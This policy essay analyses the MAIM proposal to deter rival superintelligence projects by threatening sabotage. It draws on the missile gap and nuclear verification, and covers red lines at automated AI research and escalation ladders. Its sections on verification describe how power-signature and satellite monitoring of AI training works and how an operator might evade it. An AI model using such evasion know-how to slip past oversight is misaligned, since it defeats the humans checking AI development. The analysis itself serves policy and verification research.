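A government that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds has to know roughly how close the project is. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies had the easier task of counting Soviet missiles, and most of them got the number badly wrong.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later boasted that his factories were mass-producing the missiles. Washington had almost no spies with access to the programme, and foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union. Bird and Bird, two former CIA analysts, recount in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the US Air Force forecast in 1960 that Moscow would have about 200 missiles by mid-1961. The Army and Navy forecast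 about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between. The true number was four, according to the space historian Dwayne Day in *Of myths and missiles*.

All the agencies relied on a few test flights and rough guesses about what Soviet factories could produce. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest estimate. British analysts saw much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth, so the Americans' assumptions were partly to blame for the error. It was also hard to show that missiles did not exist, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Day describes how Air Force analysts kept assuming there were missiles in the areas nobody had photographed. Meanwhile, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

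Satellites settled the argument. The first fully successful mission of the Corona programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, after four years of overestimating, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in a secret paper that the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They still thought they had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas, and the Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers.

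### What satellites could count

By 1968 American analysts trusted their photographs enough to state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new missile complexes in the past year. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* says this confidence made the 1972 arms agreements possible, because each side could check the other with its own satellites without admitting inspectors. Richard Helms, the CIA director, said at the time that President Nixon could sign because he had confidence in the intelligence estimates.

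But the agreements mainly limited things that satellites could count. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons banned new silos and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines, but did not limit warheads. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, which the agreement allowed.

American officials had considered a ban on testing missiles that carry several warheads. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American spy satellites, looked for a definition that both sides could check, and found none. Such a missile releases several objects in space, but the spy satellites did too, because they dropped their film to Earth in capsules. Neither an object's weight nor the way it fell reliably showed whether it was a warhead or a film capsule. Another obstacle to a ban was that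 the United States was about to deploy such missiles itself. Still, the episode shows that even in the nuclear case, the superpowers had trouble limiting things that looked alike from a distance.

A nuclear test is hard to hide. According to the Modern War Institute essay, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. But a developer could finish a superintelligent system without releasing anything a rival could collect this way.

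### Arnold's four problems

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the MAIM proposal needs each side to follow the other's progress closely, and gave four reasons why neither can.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they are an imperfect measure of progress, which also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent much less on it than American companies spent on comparable models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, even though DeepSeek had released a preview two months earlier. As with the missile gap, analysts misjudged the other side's progress partly because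 of what they expected to see.

Outsiders can now judge compute quite well. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. No American agency could have estimated Soviet missile forces this well in 1959. But compute doesn't measure progress directly. If it did, a gap this large would probably mean China was years behind, whereas Wildeford and Delaney put its lag at about six months in 2025. The estimate also doesn't show what Huawei's chips are being used for.

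**AI progress may outpace intelligence gathering.** Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, which would give rivals time to act. But even a year is short compared with the missile gap, and most of it might pass before a rival noticed anything.

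On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that while testing unreleased models each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are still withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. A foreign government that judged American progress by the models on sale would have underestimated it. The two companies made similar discoveries at about the same time, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other, but both are American, so this would not reassure Beijing.

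**Many laboratories are developing AI.** Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States and several in Europe. This makes new ideas hard to track, because they could come from any of these laboratories. Data centres are easier to track, because only a few are large enough for the biggest training runs. He thinks China has the easier task, since American laboratories have poor security and Chinese companies have strong ties to a state that watches its citizens closely. But many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which American analysts can download and test. This reveals only what those companies have finished.

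**Spying to monitor looks like spying to steal.** An agent who can read a laboratory's progress reports can often copy its research too, and the victim cannot tell whether the agent came to monitor or to steal. Satellite photographs of silos did not raise this suspicion, because nobody could build a missile from them. Spy flights over a rival's territory were more provocative. Soviet protests helped persuade President Eisenhower to suspend the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the missile gap dispute, and in 1960 the Soviet Union shot down one of the planes.

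Arnold also expects disinformation. Khrushchev exaggerated his strength to frighten Washington, but a state that feared sabotage would want to seem further behind than it was, and could do so just by not releasing its best models.

A policy of sabotage makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that has promised to act on an alarm has to decide whether to believe it. Hendrycks and Khoja's point that any race to superintelligence carries such dangers is therefore only a partial answer.

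### How often an alarm would be right

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because dangerous projects are rare.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the projects a government watches are close to superintelligence. Its analysts raise an alarm over 80 per cent of those and, by mistake, over 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are close to superintelligence, and analysts raise an alarm over 40 of them. They also raise an alarm over 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 alarms, 40 are therefore correct, or about 30 per cent.

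In the earlier example of when to attack, a government did best to sabotage a project if it thought the chance that the project was dangerous was above 10 per cent, or above 20 per cent if attacks worked only half the time. Such a government would attack after every one of these alarms. Seven out of ten attacks would hit harmless projects, and ten of the 50 dangerous projects would go undetected.

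| Dangerous projects detected | Harmless projects that cause an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 99% | 10% | 34% |
| 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 96% | 1% | 83% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes an alarm much more likely to be correct, while detecting nearly every dangerous project barely helps. A second alarm from an independent source would also help, raising the chance that the project is dangerous from 30 to 77 per cent. But intelligence sources are often less independent than they look, as when all the American agencies relied on the same few Soviet test flights. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If analysts review a harmless project every month with a 10 per cent chance of error each time, and the errors are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

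In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps concludes that a faster race might be safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and that quick, open progress would shorten it. The missile gap partly supports this, since the danger of misjudgement fell once the facts were clear. But the facts became clear because the United States had time to build satellites. A faster race would leave less time to correct mistakes, and companies that expect sabotage might not race in the open.

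### The arms control dead zone

Arms control specialists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in another chapter of the same collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for such agreements. They think a technology is easy to regulate when its military uses look different from its civilian ones and when it is used in only a small part of the economy. Nuclear technology meets the second condition especially well, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks nuclear sites, can visit a power plant without learning much about the country's conventional forces.

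The same AI system might organise a company's deliveries or an army's drones, and both the economy and the armed forces increasingly depend on such systems. To find out what a model was for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it, which are the secrets a rival would most like to have. States would therefore rather have no agreement than accept the inspections it required, even if both would benefit from restraint. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

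Vaynman and Volpe add that governments can sometimes create the differences that inspectors need to tell military technology from civilian. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in remote, hardened silos, while space agencies kept using launch pads above ground, so a photograph was enough to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to do something similar for weapons that use AI, for example by running them on separate hardware or requiring technical markers. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets.

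The cartel would do little for MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly want to stop an intelligence recursion, and a commercial company might well be the first to attempt one. Under a marker that separated military from civilian AI, that company's project would count as civilian. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible, because companies profit from publicity. The announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI only partly fits this assumption, because the companies publicised the discovery but withheld the details.

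Under some nuclear treaties, inspectors could tell similar-looking weapons apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will prove harmful. Measuring only whether a data centre is training a model looks more achievable.

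### How ready are the methods?

The most detailed survey of the options is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). It gives inspectors two tasks, confirming that a state's declared AI work is what the state says it is and that the state is not doing large-scale work it has not declared. It proposes six fairly independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues judge that a state determined to cheat could probably get round the first three layers, which are technical, until research improves them. The other three rely on people and could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work if staff were loyal or frightened.

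**Finding hidden sites.** According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The gigawatt sites of 2026 use a hundred times as much power. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that secret data centres would be hard to detect, and recommends tracking the AI chips instead.

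Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it looked only for large sites and located only 15 per cent of the chips. Another 1.1 million or so were in Chinese hands. If each of those were as powerful as an H100, they could fill about 110 sites of the smallest size that satellites reliably find. A developer would struggle to train one leading model across so many sites with today's methods. But if dangerous models come to need less compute, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of an agreement. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the problem growing, but China would have to open its own chip factories to inspection too.

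A state could also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a 100,000-chip centre on the seabed is possible but very hard to maintain, because the hardware needs constant repairs during large training runs. A converted mine would be easier to run, and builders could pass off the construction as mining.

**Measuring electricity.** At a known site, an inspector could clamp a meter to the power cable, and the operator would find it hard to falsify the readings. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm and tests it on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training,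 the method caught at least 96 per cent of runs with a 1 per cent false alarm rate.

The figures in the last row of the table each apply to a single five-minute reading. A site produces 288 readings a day, which would cause about three false alarms, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the readings over a whole day. Even against the best disguise they found, this caught at least 87 per cent of runs, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. If 5 per cent of sites were training secretly, about 98 per cent of alarms would be correct. In small experiments, the disguise also required about two to four times as much compute.

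In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) pointed out that nobody had systematically tested such methods against an operator trying to evade them, and that heavy power use could come from climate simulations or financial modelling as easily as from AI. Kimpson and colleagues have since tested their method against evasion, though only in simulation, and they concede that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off their detector. Some tests on real chips have begun. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers recorded the current that an Nvidia H200 chip drew while it served users and, in some trials, secretly trained a model as well. That test covered a single chip, which is far from the scale of a data centre with hundreds of thousands.

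A power meter has another weakness as a guard against intelligence recursion. Kimpson and colleagues look for training and treat inference, which means running a finished model, as harmless. But a company that set 100,000 copies of an AI researcher to work would be doing inference on a vast scale. The meter could show that the company was training the next model, but not whether people or AI had designed it.

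*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. If a dispute arose, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded codes. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of that work and compare the results. The hardware company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot of this kind. Amodo has a commercial interest in the idea and supplied the equipment for the H200 test.

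If these methods work, they weaken the argument for a dead zone, because Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors have to see secrets to check them. Even then, they would show only that a state had described its computing honestly, and the two governments would still have to agree on what to forbid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very hard to build checks that a highly capable AI system could not defeat.

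| Method | Does it need the rival's consent? | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | In use, but weak below about 10 megawatts |
| Spying and intercepted signals | No | In use, with uncertain results |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Usually | Could start soon, but depends on staff being willing to talk |
| Power and current sensors | Yes | Tested in simulation and on individual chips |
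| Recording traffic and rerunning work | Yes | Research designs and early pilots |
| Security features in chips | Yes | Needs chips that both sides trust |

### Do the threats or the inspections come first?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections. This looks circular, because the threat works only if the state making it can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and the inspections are supposed to make that possible. Until inspections are in place, a state that gives up its dangerous project may be attacked anyway, and so gains little.

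Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the process can start with what each state can do alone. Intelligence services already spy on foreign AI projects, and the danger of sabotage gives governments a reason to develop better methods. Without that pressure, they argue, states "are not going to rush to implement verification measures". The first two rows of the table support them, because neither method needs the rival's permission. The nuclear record also supports them, because rough surveillance came before the agreements and precise inspection came last. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in 1960, the two sides agreed in 1972 to limit weapons that satellites could count, and the INF Treaty brought regular inspections on both sides' territory after 1987.

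Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as evidence that a severe enough shock can bring rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within a year, though it left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Both governments had feared a war that neither wanted. This suggests that a serious accident with AI might do as much to bring about inspections as a threat of sabotage, and with less danger.

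Inspection would also be riskier for an AI power than it was for a nuclear one. The Soviet Union could let American satellites count its silos because the silos were hard to destroy and its submarines stayed hidden. Under MAIM, data centres are supposed to remain easy to attack, so a list of declared sites would also be a list of targets. A state that was secretly racing would refuse to provide one, but a state with nothing to hide would have more reason to agree, since a false alarm could otherwise lead to an attack on it.

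Hendrycks and Khoja hope that this difference would make a refusal revealing. A refusal would be some evidence, but a government might also refuse because it feared industrial spying or did not want a rival to know how weak its AI was. Refusals to cooperate have misled governments before. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, but after the 2003 invasion the Americans found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

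The reply to the circularity objection therefore works only if crude monitoring has time to develop into inspection and dangerous projects continue to need data centres too large to hide. The INF Treaty came 27 years after the first satellite photographs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, predicts that the planned talks between the United States and China on AI safety will take at least a year or two and produce a patchwork of arrangements instead of one treaty. China still has no agency with clear authority to assess the risks of advanced AI, and the American system for testing models is voluntary and incomplete. Neither government has a body ready to carry out inspections, even if both agreed to allow them.

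## What act would cross the line, and would it be recognised?

Inspectors can report a violation only if governments have agreed on what counts as one. This was easy for the worst nuclear act, because a nuclear explosion over a city is a single event that everybody would recognise within minutes. Building superintelligence, by contrast, takes years of work by thousands of people, and most of it looks like ordinary software development.

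### The proposed red line

A red line is an act that a state has threatened, openly or by implication, to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues draw theirs at intelligence recursion, meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development" as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. Even if recursion made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks later wrote on X that a fleet of thousands of AIs doing such research was an example of a red line, and that rivals could see and disrupt it.

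In MIRI's essay on the proposal, David Abecassis judged this line against seven conditions drawn from the deterrence literature. The table compares how well a nuclear attack and an intelligence recursion meet them.

| Condition for deterrence | Nuclear attack | Intelligence recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | Met, since the attack is the line | Doubtful, since partial automation may be enough |
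| 2. The other side can monitor the line | Met | Doubtful from outside the company |
| 3. The other side can communicate the line clearly | Met | Easy to put in words, but "fully autonomous" has no agreed measure |
| 4. It is able to carry out the threat | Met while enough weapons survive | Sabotage would probably delay a project, not end it |
| 5. It is willing to carry out the threat | Credible against an all-out attack | It would have to risk war over a danger it can only estimate |
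| 6. The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Met | Only if sabotage nearly always works, or the rival has a good alternative |
| 7. The rival responds to costs and benefits | Assumed | Assumed, but private companies run the projects |

On the seventh condition, Abecassis adds that a government may let its companies continue because it fears that interfering at all would make it lose the race. That government would be weighing gains and losses, but not in the way the threat requires.

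His main complaint is that a state that waits for AI systems to take over research entirely is reacting at the last possible moment. He also expects rivals to approach that line in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing, as aggressors have done in Ukraine and around Taiwan. A company might let AI write its code in January, run its experiments in April and propose them in July, while a human still approves each one. No single step would be large enough to justify an attack. The company could also keep that human approver indefinitely and deny that its research was fully autonomous.

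Drawing the line further back, at any model capable of doing such research, would catch ordinary commercial products, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model often improves a good deal with more training or better tools. A company could therefore cross the line without intending to or even knowing it.

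### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most detailed figures so far. It covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The research figure uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which Lü (2026) describes in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the level just below full autonomy, "AI leads", a person sets a broad goal, Anthropic's model Claude does most of the work, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions. For example, when a data pipeline fails overnight, an engineer can give Claude the error report and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then finds the cause, writes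 and tests a repair, and reruns the pipeline.

By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic had therefore not started a recursion, on a strict reading of the red line.

The figure is only a rough measure of how Anthropic divides work between people and AI. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It accepts that the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective, and that comparing companies would require a common method and outside checks.

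The figure doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times at 26 per cent. At 90 per cent, with people still doing a tenth of the work, it is ten times, the speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues used to illustrate a recursion. The real gain could be smaller, because AI needs time and chips to do its share, or larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. Either way, much of what rivals fear could happen before anyone crossed the line. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar criticism of an Anthropic risk report, which it thought had overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation.

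Estimates of the actual speed-up vary. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output there, though some of his colleagues disagree. After later studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help accounted for much of the difference (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

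A foreign intelligence service could hardly expect better access than METR had. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. A rival government reading the published version would therefore know the conclusion but be unable to check it.

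Other companies have not published comparable figures. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). Lü reports that OpenAI's system is weakest at deciding what to work on. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lü cites only one example from Google DeepMind, a circuit design by its AlphaEvolve system that Google has built into its next generation of AI chips.

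The nearest Chinese example in Lü's article comes from Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu. He said that an agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of getting a smaller model to run on Chinese-made chips, a job that took two weeks. Tang thought full self-improvement was still far off. An American analyst could not turn this into a percentage, and a Chinese analyst would have the same trouble with OpenAI's intern. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It adds that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

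### Would there be time to respond?

Breakout time is how long a rival needs to get from permitted activity to a decisive capability. The threat of sabotage works only if the other side can detect the change, decide what to do and carry out an attack within that time. The following timeline uses invented but fairly optimistic figures.

| Step | Time taken | Weeks since the recursion began |
|---|---|---|
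| Analysts notice the recursion and confirm it | 6 weeks | 6 |
| The government decides to act | 3 weeks | 9 |
| Hackers secretly sabotage the project | 3 weeks | 12 |
| The government sees that the project is continuing and orders an open cyberattack | 8 weeks | 20 |
| It sees that this has failed too and orders a missile strike | 8 weeks | 28 |

If the recursion produces superintelligence in three weeks, it finishes before anyone notices. If it takes 26 weeks, there is time for both cyberattacks but not for the missile strike, unless the cyberattacks slow the project. If it takes a year, there is time for all three attacks, with 24 weeks to spare.

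Abecassis wrote only that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days to weeks, whereas they expect months to years. If they are right, a single attack is probably feasible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to climb the escalation ladder one step at a time, which takes more than six months in the example, so the low end of the range they expect is too short for the approach they recommend.

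The months or years also count from the start of a recursion, and people may not agree on when it began. If the share of research that Claude leads followed an S-shaped curve through 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, it would pass 90 per cent around February 2027. Two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the remaining tasks, such as choosing what to research, may be the hardest to automate. But a government that planned to start watching closely once AI led most of the work might have only a few months to prepare.

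### Iran's enrichment levels

The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear proliferation, where it usually means the time a country needs to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share, and inspectors can measure the enrichment from a sample.

| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Share of the enrichment work for a bomb already done |
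|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | None |
| 4% | Power stations | About three quarters |
| 20% | Research reactors | About nine tenths |
| 60% | Very little civilian use | Nearly all |
| 90% | Weapons | All |

In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. American officials estimated that this lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. President Trump left the agreement in 2018. Iran reached 60 per cent in 2021, and by July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

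A threat is clearer when it is tied to a number. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon bomb at the United Nations and said that Iran must not complete the medium-enrichment stage. Analysts took this to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. Iran then kept its stock below that amount, partly by turning some of it into reactor fuel, and inspectors could confirm this.

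Iran's enrichment could be measured, but for four years after 2021 it openly enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and nobody had made clear what the response would be until Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. Iran had also found that a limit at weapons grade has the weakness Abecassis sees in the recursion line, since a country can do nearly all of the enrichment work without reaching it.

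AI developers have begun to look for a comparable number. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a set standard. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wants to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which is close to the line that Hendrycks and colleagues draw.

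Loss, like an enrichment level, is a single number that changes gradually. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to do AI research. A rival also can't measure loss without access to the model. OpenAI proposed the limits for companies to adopt individually, not for governments to enforce on each other.

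### Does a vague line work?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using loose words such as "reasonable". They accept that a line drawn at "AGI" would be too vague, but they think governments could start with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks.

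US policy on Taiwan is the best-known example of deliberate vagueness. Since 1979 the United States has sold the island weapons without promising to fight for it, a policy called strategic ambiguity, and China has not invaded. Washington is vague about how it would respond, but everybody would recognise the act it wants to prevent, an invasion fleet crossing the strait. MAIM has the opposite problem, because the threatened response, sabotage, is fairly clear, but the act that would provoke it is not.

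Vague threats have done much less to prevent acts that are hard to classify. Since 2020, China has sent military aircraft across the middle of the Taiwan Strait more and more often and held large exercises around the island, without any single step leading to war. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The hackers were apparently not deterred from preparing for a blackout, though they have not caused one across several states, which would be unmistakable. It is hard to know how much the nuclear threat helped prevent that, since a rival may have had no wish to cause a blackout in peacetime.

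AI research is more like the preparations than the blackout. If a state finished a superintelligent system, others might easily recognise it, but by then the threat would have failed to deter it.

The comparison with legal terms like "reasonable" has a similar gap. Such terms are workable because courts decide what they mean, case by case, and both sides have to accept the ruling. The United States and China have no such court. Talks between them could partly fill that role, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a line need not be perfect to have some effect. A Chinese official who knew that Washington was alarmed by automated research would probably be more careful, even without knowing exactly how much was too much. If talks fail, they say, the rival would learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line. That is less reassuring, because the rival would find out where the line was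 only by being attacked, and might not agree that it had crossed it.

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would draw the line at something easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in data centres. This would mean deterring states from developing advanced AI at all, instead of waiting until they are close to superintelligence. A chip factory takes years to build, so breakout time would be long and an attacker would have time to try again.

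Anthropic also calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium and cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But they use the comparison to argue for keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states, not for limiting the great powers. A limit on compute would also restrain a recursion directly, because the thousands of AI systems doing the research would need chips to run on.

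Such a limit would need regular tightening. If developers learned to get twice as much effective compute from the same chips each year, a fixed limit would allow eight times as much after three years. The limit would also come late, since American companies already have data centres that draw a gigawatt.

Abecassis concedes that earlier lines would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The chips that could run a recursion are also used for medical research, translation and customer service, and a limit low enough to be safe would restrict all of these uses. The United States would give up the most, because it has about three quarters of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues counted.

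An early line is also harder to defend with a threat. In the earlier example, a government's best choice was to attack once it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that a project would bring its rival dominance. If only one large data centre in a hundred would ever lead to dominance, the government would not bomb a new one, and its rival would know that. The threat becomes believable as the danger gets closer, but by then little time is left to act. Iran accepted its early limit of 3.67 per cent, along with inspections, in return for relief from sanctions. Limits on compute would probably need a similar bargain, since few governments would believe that a rival would start a war over a chip factory.

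## Would an attack on an AI project stay limited?

Under the proposal, a government enforcing a red line would begin with mild interference and escalate only if the rival continued. Both sides would need to recognize where one level of force ended and the next began, or one might respond to a small attack as if it were a large one.

### The ladder and its Cold War models

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder with five rungs. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how easily both sides would notice each step up.

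| Rung | Examples | Would both sides notice the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking staff phones | Starting point |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Often not, since spies and saboteurs break in the same way |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, hacking a data centre or its power plant | Only if the victim can rule out an accident |
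| Physical strike | Missiles on a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Partly, since nobody has said how many is "many" |

The best-known nuclear escalation ladder is in *On Escalation* (1965) by the former RAND strategist Herman Kahn. It has 44 rungs, from "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war", divided by six thresholds. Kahn wanted to show that leaders would still have choices after the first nuclear explosion, and 24 of his rungs lie above the threshold he called "no nuclear use".

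Kahn assumed that the superpowers might spare each other's homelands while fighting a local nuclear war elsewhere. By his ordering, a missile strike on a data centre in Tennessee would be a graver step than using a nuclear weapon on a foreign battlefield. The AI ladder reaches that step on its fourth rung, before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. But Kahn's ordering doesn't have to hold. In four days of fighting in May 2025, India and Pakistan attacked air bases on each other's territory, and neither used nuclear weapons.

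Schelling explained why some limits hold better than others. Enemies at war can seldom negotiate, so each has to guess where the other expects it to stop, and both tend to settle on a line that stands out. His example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War kept off the battlefield. They could all understand a rule of no gas at all, but without talking they could not have worked out how much gas was acceptable or where.

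Schelling considered the first use of nuclear weapons the clearest line. The smallest nuclear bombs may do no more damage than a large load of conventional ones, so the line rests more on tradition than on physics. It has held since 1945 because each government expects the others to treat it as special.

By this standard, the escalation ladder for attacks on AI projects has one good threshold, the first physical strike. A missile hitting a data centre is public, and the victim can usually trace it. The lower steps are much less distinct, since a company that found intruders in its network would not know whether they meant to spy or do damage.

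Covert and open attacks differ mainly in what the victim knows. The attacker can't control that, so an attack a government plans as covert may become an open one. Stuxnet's makers wanted it to stay secret, but it spread beyond Natanz, and a security company in Belarus found it in June 2010.

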